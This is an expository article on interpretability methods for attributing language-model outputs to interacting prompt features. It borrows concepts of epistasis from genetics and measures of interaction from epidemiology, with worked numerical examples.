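# Attributing model behavior when prompt features interact non-additively

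## Why scoring prompt features one at a time fails

Attribution means assigning credit for a language model's output to the parts of its prompt. A doctor may want to know which line of a patient's notes led a model to suggest a diagnosis, and a developer may want to know which of forty instructions made a chatbot refuse a request. The most common methods give each part of the prompt a separate score. These scores describe the model correctly only if the effects of the parts are additive, and in language they often are not. For example, the effect of the word "not" on the mood of a sentence depends on what it negates. Geneticists, who call this epistasis, and epidemiologists, who call it synergy or interaction, met the same problem long before language models existed.

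### Masking and the value function

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). A prompt affects the answer only by changing these probabilities.

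A prompt feature is any part of the prompt that an analyst can keep, remove or swap, such as a token, word, sentence, instruction or worked example. The right size depends on the task. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses single words as features when a model judges film reviews, and whole sentences when it answers questions from Wikipedia articles.

To find out what a feature does, the analyst masks it, by removing it or replacing it with a neutral or random substitute, and runs the model again. The choice of masking method affects the scores. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the word with a special mask token, while some researchers draw a substitute at random from other inputs.

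Comparing runs requires one number per run. The value function v(S) is the model's output, as one number, when only the features in the set S are present and the rest are masked. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, illustrate it with the sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original". If S contains words 1, 2, 5 and 6, the model sees "The sequel", two mask tokens, and "the original". (Kang and colleagues use the letter S the other way round, for the masked words, so a reader who moves between the two papers has to watch for the switch.)

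The number is often the log-odds, or logit, of an answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability and the logarithm is natural. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 95% gives about 3, and 5% gives about −3. Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct answer token. For longer answers, Kang and colleagues measure how likely the model is to produce, from the masked prompt, the answer it gave to the full prompt. Effects that add up on one of these scales may not add up on another.

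### Additivity and the interaction contrast

In an additive model of the prompt, every feature i contributes a fixed amount aᵢ, whatever else is present:

v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of aᵢ over all i in S

Here v(∅) is the output with every feature masked. Additive models are appealing because they need few parameters. Twenty features allow 1,048,576 different masked prompts, and an additive model predicts the output on all of them from 21 numbers.

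With two features, A and B, there are four possible prompts, and one quantity shows whether the additive model fits them. It is the interaction contrast:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

If the model is additive, substituting v(neither) + a for v(A), and so on, makes everything cancel and the contrast is zero. For two features the converse holds too: a zero contrast means that an additive model fits all four values exactly. Regrouping the terms gives a more intuitive reading:

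[v(AB) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(neither)]

The interaction contrast between prompt features A and B is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so the contrast is a property of the pair rather than of either feature alone.

The simplest attribution score, leave-one-out, is how far the output falls when one feature is masked and all the others are kept. For A, that is v(AB) − v(B), which by the line above equals the effect of A on its own plus the whole interaction contrast. The score for B also contains the whole contrast, so the sum of the two scores differs from the joint effect, v(AB) − v(neither), by exactly the contrast.

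### Redundancy, conjunction and exclusive-or

The numbers below are invented log-odds, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Leave-one-out, A | Leave-one-out, B | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −9 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Redundancy | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Conjunction | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exclusive-or | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

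Scoring features one at a time can miss redundant features. If a model is asked whether the message "Bonjour Anna, merci" is French, either French word is enough for a confident yes. Masking one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both leave-one-out scores are zero, the same scores that two irrelevant words would get. Yet masking both words lowers the probability of a yes from 95% to 5%. The example is adapted from the post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, by MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in which a classifier still answers "French" with very high probability after a single word of a long French sentence is replaced with an English one.

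Philosophers call this overdetermination. On a simple counterfactual account, C causes E only if E would not have happened without C. When two causes are present and either would have sufficed alone, neither passes this test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited this test, so researchers who intervene on one thing at a time will systematically miss such causes. The problem also arises in ordinary engineering. *ModelLens* (2026), which presents a system for recommending AI models for a task, compares leave-one-out scores with Shapley-style scores, which average a feature's effect over many sets of other features. A model's name and its written description each helped a good deal alone but much less when the other was present, and the leave-one-out scores obscured this overlap.

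Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that prompts are full of repetition, since instructions recur and retrieved documents overlap. They score each part of a prompt by the information it gives about the output beyond what the other parts already give. The motive is sound, since an attacker who plants an instruction five times should not get five times the credit. But they prove that, under their definition, two exact duplicates both score zero. In their example, two passers-by give a visitor the same directions to a café. The researchers want to credit one speaker and give nothing to the repeat, but their formula gives nothing to either if the two statements carry the same information. They also state that adding a redundant part leaves the scores of the older parts unchanged, which cannot be right when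 the new part is a copy of an old one.

Conjunction is the opposite pattern. Qin and colleagues use the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means "beginner". Suppose the log-odds that the model gives "beginner" as the meaning are 3 when both words are present and −3 otherwise. Masking either word breaks the idiom and lowers the log-odds to −3, so each word has a leave-one-out score of 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the pair's actual effect. An analyst who added them would predict log-odds of −9 with both words masked, a probability of about one in eight thousand, but the model's actual probability is 5%. The analyst might also expect "green" to push the model towards "beginner" in a sentence about a green door.

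When two features interact as an exclusive-or, the sign of each feature's effect depends on whether the other is present. Kang and colleagues give a natural example in the review "Her acting never fails to impress". A model rates it as positive, and masking "never" turns the rating negative. Suppose the rating is also negative with only "fails" masked, and positive with both masked. If each change in rating shifts the log-odds by 6, "never" raises them by 6 when "fails" is present and lowers them by 6 when it is absent. Leave-one-out then gives both words a score of +6, even though masking them together leaves the rating unchanged. Kang and colleagues do find that single-feature methods credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment.

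The additive, conjunction and exclusive-or rows of the table have the same leave-one-out scores because their outputs match on every prompt that a leave-one-out analysis runs. They differ only in the output with both features masked, which the analysis never measures. Running the same prompts more often would not help, because the failure is not caused by noise. Testing each feature alone against a fully masked prompt also leaves out one case, the prompt with both features present. Together, the two methods cover all four cells, and the difference between a feature's two scores is the interaction contrast.

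### Interactions assumed to be zero

In their post, MacLeod and colleagues tell anyone who reports single-feature scores without measuring interactions to "notice that you are assuming they are 0". They reason from the fact that any function of several inputs can be written as a sum of its average, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all inputs at once. A list of single-feature scores leaves out every term after the single-input ones. Leaving them out may be a good approximation, but that is a hypothesis about the model that needs to be tested.

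The companion paper, *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023), gives the mathematics for replacing inputs with random draws. It defines the interaction between two inputs as what remains of the output after subtracting the average output and the part that each input explains alone. If the analyst draws the two substitutes independently, this remainder is again the interaction contrast, with each masked cell averaged over the substitutes. The remainder is (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) for a function that multiplies its inputs x and y, and zero for a function that adds them.

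In the post, MacLeod and colleagues also suggest masking a group of features together and comparing the change in output with the sum of the changes from masking each feature alone, a check that takes little compute. If the two differ, the group contains an interaction, though the check does not locate it. If they agree, the interactions are either absent or cancel out. A prompt in which they cancel is easy to construct. Suppose it contains both the redundant pair and the conjunction from the table, and the two pairs do not affect each other. Masking all four words lowers the output by 6 + 6 = 12, and the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0, 6 and 6 also sum to 12, so the check misses two large interactions.

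Interactions can involve more than two features, and the number involved is called the order of the interaction. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. They then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, whether it is true or false that you should not pull it. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP, a popular single-feature method based on Shapley values, attributed the error most strongly to the two occurrences of "trolley", which is hard to interpret because the word is harmless by itself. Their own method found a harmful interaction of order four among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", a combination typical of the original puzzle. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original version, an explanation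 that a score for "trolley" alone would hardly suggest.

### Measuring all four cells on one prompt

Epidemiologists cannot fill in a table like the one above for a single person. If a worker smoked and breathed asbestos, nobody can observe the same worker without the cigarettes or without the asbestos. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers therefore have to fill the four cells with different people and argue that the groups were comparable.

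For a language model the problem largely disappears, since anyone can run the same model on the same prompt under every masking pattern. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that we can learn what a model might have answered to a different prompt by giving it that prompt. Because sampling is random, one run yields only one of many possible answers, so the analyst must either run the prompt often enough to estimate the probabilities or read them directly from the model. Beckers is arguing against researchers who ask, in effect, which answer the model would have given to a different prompt if the random draw had been the same. Answering that question requires access to the sampling procedure. A value function built on the probabilities does not depend on which side is right.

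Two limits remain. The first is that every additional feature doubles the number of masking patterns to test. The second is that some features don't correspond to a single change in the prompt. An analyst can mask the word "never" in a particular review, but "the effect of the patient's sex on the model's advice" is ambiguous, because a prompt can convey a patient's sex in many wordings and the model may respond differently to each. Epidemiologists call an intervention ill-defined if it comes in several versions with different outcomes, and *Compared to What?* (2026) applies the term to prompts. It also borrows their remedies, which are to specify the intervention more narrowly, to show that the effect is stable across wordings, or to establish when an average over wordings is meaningful.

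Even when all four numbers are known exactly, the meaning of a non-zero contrast is still open to interpretation. Genetics and epidemiology have the most to offer here, because researchers in both fields have argued for decades over what a departure from additivity means. Geneticists have asked whether it reflects the biology or only the scale chosen to measure the trait. Epidemiologists have asked whether two exposures must act through a common mechanism if they do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Both questions also apply to "green" and "hand".

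## Epistasis: how genetics defines and measures interaction

### Three meanings of one word

William Bateson coined the word epistasis in 1909 for cases in which one gene hides the effect of another, according to Beerenwinkel, Pachter and Sturmfels in *Epistasis and shapes of fitness landscapes*. In Labradors, for example, one gene makes the pigment black or brown, and another controls whether that pigment reaches the coat. A dog with two non-working copies of the second gene is yellow, whichever version of the first gene it has. Breeders noticed such cases because they distort Mendel's ratios. Two parents that each have one working and one non-working copy of both genes should have four kinds of puppy in the ratio 9:3:3:1. The last two kinds are both yellow, so the observed ratio is nine black to three brown to four yellow.

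In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher used a similar word, "epistacy", in a different sense. Suppose a researcher predicts the height of everyone in a population by adding up the average effects of the gene variants each person carries. Fisher's epistasis is the part of the variation between people that this sum misses because genes at different places in the genome combine non-additively. It is a property of a population rather than a pair of genes. The average effects depend on how common each variant is, so two populations with the same biology can show different amounts of it, a point that *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* makes.

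Many biologists now use "epistasis" in a broader, functional sense, for any case in which a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. This sense compares particular genotypes and does not refer to a population. The labels vary between authors. The geneticist Patrick Phillips reserves "functional" for molecular interactions between gene products and uses "compositional" when a variant's effect depends on its genetic context, as *A Developmental Systems Perspective on Epistasis* summarises. *Epistasis in a Model of Molecular Signal Transduction* uses "physiological" instead.

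An interaction can be epistasis in one of these senses but not in another. Masking always produces a non-zero interaction contrast, because the masked gene has an effect in one background and none in another. But the contrast can also be non-zero without masking, since both genes may have some effect in every background. The interaction contrast of two prompt features measures epistasis in the functional sense, because it compares four versions of a single prompt.

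### Magnitude, sign and reciprocal sign epistasis

Biologists sort functional epistasis by whether one mutation changes only the size of another's effect or also its direction. The growth rates below are invented, with the wild type (the unmutated organism) set at 100.

| Type | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Effect of A without B / with B | Effect of B without A / with A | Interaction contrast |
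|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | +10 / +20 | +20 / +30 | +10 |
| Sign | 100 | 110 | 120 | 115 | +10 / −5 | +20 / +5 | −15 |
| Reciprocal sign | 100 | 90 | 80 | 120 | −10 / +40 | −20 / +30 | +50 |

In magnitude epistasis, each mutation helps in both backgrounds, but by a different amount in each. In sign epistasis, at least one mutation helps in one background and harms in the other. When this is true of both mutations, the epistasis is reciprocal. The type depends on how large the interaction contrast is compared with the separate effects. For example, a contrast of −15 reverses an effect of +10 but only shrinks an effect of +30. The exclusive-or between "never" and "fails" in the film review is reciprocal sign epistasis.

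Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015) give a measured example in *The context-dependence of mutations*, using a protein domain that binds a short piece of another protein, its ligand. The mutation H372A in the domain weakens the binding by 2.05 kilocalories per mole, and the mutation T-2F in the ligand weakens it by 2.22. But if the ligand already carries T-2F, H372A strengthens the binding by 1.71. Either mutation alone spoils the fit between the two molecules, and adding the other largely restores it.

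Sign epistasis matters for evolution because, when mutations are rare, a population usually changes by one mutation at a time, and natural selection favours only the steps that raise fitness. In the last row of the table, a population at 100 cannot reach 120 this way because either first step lowers its fitness. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) reviews models of fitness landscapes between two extremes. At one extreme, the landscape is purely additive and has a single peak, meaning a genotype fitter than all those one mutation away. At the other, every genotype has an independent random fitness. With 20 sites that can each mutate, a genotype then has 20 neighbours and is fitter than all of them with probability 1/21, so about 50,000 of the roughly one million genotypes are peaks. Real landscapes are less rugged.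 A developer who edits a prompt one phrase at a time and keeps only the improvements can get stuck in the same way, because two edits that each make the answers worse may improve them when combined.

### What to expect of a double mutant

To test whether two genes interact, a geneticist measures the wild type, the two single mutants and the double mutant, then compares the double mutant with the result expected if the mutations acted independently. Researchers have to choose the rule that gives this expectation, called the null or "neutrality function". *Defining genetic interaction* (Mani, St.Onge et al., 2008) compared four such rules used for yeast. Fitness W here is a mutant's growth rate divided by the wild type's. The example in the table supposes single mutants with fitness 0.8 and 0.7 and a double mutant with fitness 0.60.

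| Rule | Expected fitness of the double mutant | In the example | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of Wx and Wy | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Product | Wx × Wy | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| Log | log₂[(2^Wx − 1)(2^Wy − 1) + 1] | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Additive | Wx + Wy − 1 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The same double mutant is sicker than expected under the Minimum rule and healthier than expected under the other three. Geneticists call the first result a negative or synergistic interaction, and the second a positive or alleviating one. The rules agree only in special cases, such as when one mutation has no effect by itself.

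Under the Minimum rule, growth depends on its slowest process, so a milder defect elsewhere makes no further difference. The other three rules multiply the effects of the mutations, but each uses a different measure of fitness. The Product rule multiplies the growth rates themselves. In the time wild-type cells take to double, a mutant population grows by a factor of 2^W. The Additive rule multiplies the final population sizes relative to the wild type's, which are 2^(W − 1), and is additive because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents. The Log rule multiplies the numbers of new cells, 2^W − 1. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* explains that the Product rule also becomes additive on a logarithmic scale, since the logarithm of a product is a sum.

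Mani and colleagues chose between the rules by assuming that few pairs of genes share a specific function, so under a good rule most double mutants should be close to expectation. Among pairs with moderate defects, the Minimum rule did worst by this standard. More fundamentally, it misses epistasis in Bateson's original sense, in which one mutation masks another. The double mutant is then exactly as sick as the sicker single mutant, which counts as no interaction under this rule. In a set of 323 gene pairs, 12 interacted under the Product or Additive rule but not under the Minimum rule. Of those 12, 10 had a known functional link, compared with 35 of all 323.

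The choice of rule considerably changed which interactions were identified. A later study remeasured 71 pairs that an earlier screen had reported as synergistic under the Minimum rule. The screen had placed 63 of these interactions in its weaker grades. The same new growth measurements confirmed 53 of those 63 under the Minimum rule but only 21 under the Product rule. At the time, more than half of the 13,901 synergistic interactions in a public yeast database rested solely on studies that used the Minimum rule. The Additive rule predicts a negative growth rate when the fitnesses of two mutants add up to less than 1, so any double mutant that grows at all appears to show an alleviating interaction.

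The largest yeast project scores its results against the Product rule. As *TheCellMap.org* outlines, the researchers mate a strain that carries one mutation with an array of strains that each carry another, select the offspring with both, and use colony size as a measure of these double mutants' fitness. *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (Costanzo et al., 2016) describes more than 23 million double mutants and identifies about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, roughly 4% of the total, though the exact share depends on the threshold. Genes with similar lists of partners tended to work in the same pathway or protein complex, which let the researchers group genes by function.

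*The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) used these data to test the rules again. Where the fitter of the two single mutants grew at 72% of the normal rate, the median double mutant differed from the Product expectation by −0.8%, compared with −16.8% for the Minimum rule and +9.8% for the Additive rule. Individual pairs varied widely, with the middle half of the deviations spanning 8 to 10 percentage points. Two mathematical models of cell growth also produced the Product rule, with small deviations, which gives it some support beyond convenience.

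There is no comparable rule for a language model's output. The yeast researchers could calibrate theirs because they had good reason to think that most genes have unrelated functions. To apply the method to prompts, an analyst would first have to show that most pairs of prompt features are independent on some scale.

### Interactions from a reference and interactions on average

With three or more features, choosing a scale is not enough, because the interaction between two of them may depend on the others. Greene (2023), in *A Primer for the Walsh transform*, works through an example with three sites, each either unmutated or mutated. The eight genotypes have these values:

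| Mutated sites | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 77 | 115 | 113 | 93 | 72 | 129 | 86 |

When site 2 is unmutated, the interaction contrast between sites 1 and 3 is 72 − 77 − 113 + 100 = −18. In this background, site 3 shows sign epistasis, since mutating it adds 13 by itself but subtracts 5 once site 1 has mutated. When site 2 is mutated, the contrast is 86 − 93 − 129 + 115 = −21. The average over the two backgrounds is −19.5.

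The difference between the two contrasts, −21 − (−18) = −3, is the three-way interaction. It measures how much site 2 changes the interaction between sites 1 and 3. Starting from either of the other two pairs of sites gives the same number.

The figures −18 and −3 are Möbius coefficients, which measure each interaction from one fixed reference, here the genotype with no mutations. For a set of features S, the Möbius coefficient m(S) adds and subtracts the values of all subsets T of S:

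m(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T) over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of features in S. For two features, this is the interaction contrast. Adding the coefficients recovers the data exactly. For example, the value with all three mutations is 100 − 23 + 15 + 13 + 1 − 18 + 1 − 3 = 86. Biochemists compute the same quantities under the name "mutant cycles", and Greene calls them "zero-grounded".

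The figure −19.5 comes from a Walsh coefficient, which uses every genotype:

W(S) = the sum of (−1)^(number of features in both S and T) v(T) over all sets T

For sites 1 and 3 this sum is −39 across two backgrounds, so dividing by 2 gives the average interaction. In general, with n features, one finds the average interaction among the features in a set S by dividing the sum by 2^(n − |S|) and reversing the sign if S has an odd number of members. Greene's three-way coefficient is therefore +3, although the interaction is −3. Software packages differ in these conventions, so interpreting a sign requires knowing which convention the package uses.

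Regression is a third way to summarise the data. The researcher chooses a model, for example one with only single and pairwise terms, and fits it as closely as possible to all eight values.

| Term | From the reference (Möbius) | Averaged over backgrounds (scaled Walsh) | Regression with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 98.125 | 99.625 |
| Site 1 | −23 | −32.25 | −22.25 |
| Site 2 | 15 | 15.25 | 15.75 |
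| Site 3 | 13 | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| Sites 1 and 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sites 1 and 3 | −18 | −19.5 | −19.5 |
| Sites 2 and 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All three | −3 | −3 | left out |

Poelwijk and colleagues proved that all three columns are versions of one calculation, the weighted Walsh–Hadamard transform. The Hadamard matrix H, a table of plus and minus ones, first turns the list of measured values into the Walsh sums. A weight matrix V then rescales the sums, so VH gives the background averages. Inserting a third matrix, Xᵀ, between V and H combines the sums so that only the chosen reference background remains, and VXᵀH gives the Möbius coefficients. The regression uses this same calculation but sets every Walsh sum above the chosen order to zero. This is why its highest-order terms, here the pairs, equal the background averages, while its single-site terms stay close to the effects measured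 from the reference.

The first two columns contain the same information, because all eight values can be recovered exactly from either one (an example of what physicists call gauge freedom). They can still leave very different impressions, since site 3 has an effect of 13 in one and 3.75 in the other.

The binding data illustrate why Poelwijk and colleagues favour averaging a mutation's effect over all backgrounds. H372A looks like one of the strongest determinants of binding when measured from the wild type, but its average effect is only 0.23 because it weakens binding to the original ligand and strengthens binding to the mutated one. They conclude that H372A is a conditional determinant, and that its effect in the wild type is a poor guide to related proteins.

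But averaging can also hide interactions. In *Walsh coefficients and circuits for several alleles*, Crona and Greene (2024) construct a case in which two sites interact by a small amount +ε when a third site is unmutated and by −ε when it is mutated. The average pairwise interaction is zero, and the effect appears instead as a three-way term of size 2ε. Someone who looked only at the pairwise averages would conclude that the first two sites do not interact, even though they interact in every background. Beerenwinkel and colleagues distinguish marginal epistasis, the average, from conditional epistasis, the interaction with the third site held fixed. For three sites, they list 20 elementary comparisons, called circuits, six of which are the conditional interactions between pairs.

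The Möbius coefficient of a pair needs four measurements however many other sites there are, whereas an exact Walsh coefficient needs all 2ⁿ. For a prompt of 20 words, that means four runs against about a million. But the four runs use unusual inputs, because each masks at least 18 of the 20 words. Genetics avoids this problem when its reference is a living wild type. The full prompt is a closer counterpart to the wild type than the fully masked prompt is, with masking as the mutation. Measuring from the full prompt can give a different pairwise interaction. In Greene's data, the contrast for sites 1 and 3 is −18 from the genotype with no mutations and −21 from the one with all three.

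Averaging over all combinations of mutations has a related weakness. Poelwijk and colleagues point out that most combinations would probably produce a protein that doesn't work, and that an average over such proteins reveals little about working ones. They would rather average over a representative set of functional variants but have no general method for finding one. Averaging over randomly masked prompts has a similar problem, because most of them are not sensible text.

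This assumes that each site has just two states. A site has three or more when, for example, an analyst can replace a word with any of several others. Crona and Greene show that there is then no single natural set of Walsh coefficients, so the analyst has to choose which alternatives to compare.

### Why interacting genes can look additive in a population

An additive model fits Greene's data well. Its R², the share of the variance that it explains, is 0.93 when all eight genotypes are equally common. The figure follows directly from the Walsh sums, since each contributes its own square to the variance and the contributions do not overlap:

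(129² + 61² + 15²) / (129² + 61² + 15² + 1² + 39² + 1² + 3²) = 0.9307

But the additive model gives site 3 the same effect, +3.75, in every background, while the true effects are +13, +14, −5 and −7. So a model that explains 93% of the variance has the wrong sign for one of three sites in half of the backgrounds. R² is also the faithfulness measure usually reported for explanations of language models, and it can hide the same error there.

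Natural populations show this pattern on a large scale. Molecular biologists keep finding genes that depend on one another, but most of the genetic variation in traits such as height or milk yield appears to be additive. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) try to explain this paradox in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, partly with evidence from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if genetic effects add up, identical twins should be twice as similar as fraternal twins. Strong interactions would make them more than twice as similar, because fraternal twins rarely share whole combinations of variants. Across 86 traits, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. A shared home environment could offset the effect of interactions, but Hill and colleagues think the two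 are unlikely to cancel so exactly.

Their explanation is that most gene variants are either rare or very common. Suppose the effect of variant C depends entirely on whether a person carries variant B. If almost nobody carries B, then C has nearly the same effect in everyone, and a model that just counts copies of C predicts very well. The interaction is just as strong, but few people carry the combinations that would reveal it. Hill and colleagues calculated the additive share of genetic variance for a pair of genes that interact without any built-in additive effect. The share is zero when both variants of each gene are equally common, two thirds when all frequencies are equally likely, and 87% to 92%, depending on population size, with the mostly extreme frequencies expected without selection.

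The argument fails when 100 genes can all substitute for one another, so that only an organism lacking every one of them is affected. Almost none of the variance is then additive at any of these frequencies. Hill and colleagues set such models aside because they cannot explain why siblings resemble each other. They also looked for direct evidence in maize, where crossing inbred lines makes the variants equally common. The additive share averaged 50% in such crosses and 57% in ordinary outbred populations. The difference was in the predicted direction but too small to be conclusive.

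Later work has not settled the question. *Open problems in human trait genetics* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of nearly all twin studies as strong support for the additive model, but criticizes the many researchers who now take the model for granted. In yeast, *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* reports a cross between several parent strains in which genes explained 95% to 99% of the variance in ten traits, but purely additive effects explained only 38% to 76%. These results conflict less than they seem to, because most variants in a cross between a few parents are fairly common, and Hill and colleagues would expect interactions to show when variants are common.

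The same arithmetic applies to masking if the probability of keeping a feature replaces the frequency of a variant. In the exclusive-or from the table of prompt features, the log-odds are 3 with both features or neither and −3 with only one. If an analyst keeps each feature independently with probability p and fits an additive model to the results, the additive share of the variance is 2m²/(1 + m²), where m = 2p − 1. This share is zero if the analyst masks half the features, 78% for one in ten, and 98% for one in a hundred. Light masking keeps the prompts readable, but it also makes an additive explanation look better than it is, so the explanation's R² means little without the masking rate.

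An additive model can explain most of the variance in a population and still fail to explain an individual. *Survival of the Curviest* defines a measure for each. The population measure is the share of variance that the best additive model explains. The individual measure is the sum of the effects of that individual's mutations, each measured alone against a reference, divided by the individual's actual difference from the reference. In Greene's data, the additive model explains 93% of the variance across the eight genotypes. But the genotype with all three mutations differs from the reference by −14, while the separate effects add up to −23 + 15 + 13 = +5, which has the wrong sign.

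A feature's average effect may not explain why a model gave a particular answer. Suppose a test on a thousand prompts shows that an instruction to reason step by step raises accuracy on average. That result helps a developer decide whether to include the instruction everywhere. But the instruction may not have helped with a particular prompt, because another feature of that prompt may have reversed its effect.

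### Higher-order epistasis in proteins

The best evidence on how far interactions extend beyond pairs comes from proteins, because researchers can make and test many thousands of variants. In the binding example from Poelwijk and colleagues, the three-way term is 1.67 kilocalories per mole, larger than one of the three pairwise terms measured from the wild type and smaller than the other two. But the three mutations together act as a switch between ligands, so they are not a random sample.

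Sethi and Zou's *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships* analyses ten large sets of protein variants, using a neural network designed so that its depth limits the order of the interactions it can represent. One attention layer allows pairs, two allow groups of up to four, and three allow groups of up to eight. The improvement in prediction from each added layer indicates how much the higher orders matter. The improvement varied considerably between proteins and was often modest. Higher-order terms mattered more for predicting variants far from those in the training data, and in landscapes with several peaks. One reviewer questioned the S-shaped curve that the network uses to correct for global epistasis, the apparent interaction that arises when additive effects pass through a non-linear output scale. If the curve has the wrong shape, some of the higher-order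 terms may be artefacts.

Learning such terms from limited data is harder than measuring them. In *Beyond Tokens*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026) used existing measurements of 149,361 of the 160,000 possible variants at four sites in the protein GB1. By pairing the wild type with one alternative at each site, they obtained 109,235 complete sets of 16 genotypes and computed exact Walsh coefficients for each set. They trained several kinds of model on 424 variants with at most two mutations and tested them on variants with three or four.

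None of the model designs had a detectable advantage in recovering third- or fourth-order interactions. Making a standard neural network deeper improved its recovery of third-order terms, but a linear model predicting fourth-order terms from the network's last hidden layer did worse than guessing their average.

The difficulty arises partly because the training data contained no triple mutants, whose values are needed to calculate three-way interactions among specific mutations. The models could recover these interactions only from patterns across other variants. An analyst who masks words only singly and in pairs also lacks the measurements needed to calculate three-way interactions.

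## How the measurement scale creates or removes an interaction

Mani and colleagues changed which pairs of yeast genes counted as interacting by changing the rule for predicting the double mutant's fitness. Epidemiologists have argued over the same choice of rule since the 1970s. Their case is closer to that of language models, because the risk of a disease and the chance that a model gives a particular answer are both probabilities.

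### Smoking, asbestos and lung cancer

Lecturers often introduce the subject with these lung cancer risks, which *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) took from a 1986 study by Hilt and colleagues.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.0011 | 0.0067 |
| Smoker | 0.0095 | 0.0450 |

The interaction contrast is 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = +0.0299. Among 1,000 smokers exposed to asbestos, about 30 more develop lung cancer than would if the two effects added up.

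The same four risks show a positive interaction on the additive scale, which compares them by subtraction, and a negative one on the multiplicative scale, which compares them by division. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so if the effects multiplied, both together would multiply it by 52.6. They multiply it by 40.9, which is 0.78 of that product.

Taking logarithms turns this comparison into an interaction contrast computed on log p rather than p, as with the Product rule in yeast. The contrast here is the logarithm of 0.78, or −0.25. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines interactions on the log-risk and log-odds scales by applying the ordinary definition to a transformed probability. Using odds instead of risks changes the result only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80, because p/(1 − p) is close to p when a disease is rare.

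Some studies cannot measure the risks themselves. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who already have the disease and compare them with people who do not, so they can often calculate only odds ratios. Epidemiologists therefore have several measures of departure from additive risks that need only ratios. In the table below, RR10 is the risk ratio for smoking alone, RR01 for asbestos alone and RR11 for both, each relative to people with neither exposure.

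| Measure | Formula | Smoking and asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) | RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1 | 27.2 |
| Attributable proportion | RERI / RR11 | 66% |
| Synergy index | (RR11 − 1) / [(RR10 − 1) + (RR01 − 1)] | 3.1 |

The attributable proportion is the share of the risk in doubly exposed people that comes from the interaction. The synergy index divides the joint excess risk by the sum of the separate excess risks, so a value of 1 means the risks are additive.

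RERI is the additive contrast divided by the risk with neither exposure, here 0.0299/0.0011. It always has the same sign as the contrast, but its size depends on that baseline. Suppose one pair of phrases in a prompt has a contrast of 3 percentage points when the answer's baseline probability is 0.1%, and another pair has a contrast of 30 points when the baseline is 10%. The RERI is 30 for the first pair and 3 for the second, even though the second pair's contrast is ten times as large. Averaging RERIs is also risky. *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* (Basten, van Tuijl and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers combining several studies first pool the effects of each exposure and their product term, then compute one RERI.

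These measures are also problematic when a factor lowers the risk. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia, 2020) gives the example of two drugs that each cut a risk by 75%. If their effects were additive, the joint risk ratio would be 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5, which is impossible. The paper's remedy is to treat *not* taking each drug as the exposure. For prompt features, this would mean using the prompt with the lowest probability of the answer as the baseline. Recoding one feature reverses the sign of the interaction contrast, while recoding both leaves it unchanged, but either way the denominator of RERI changes.

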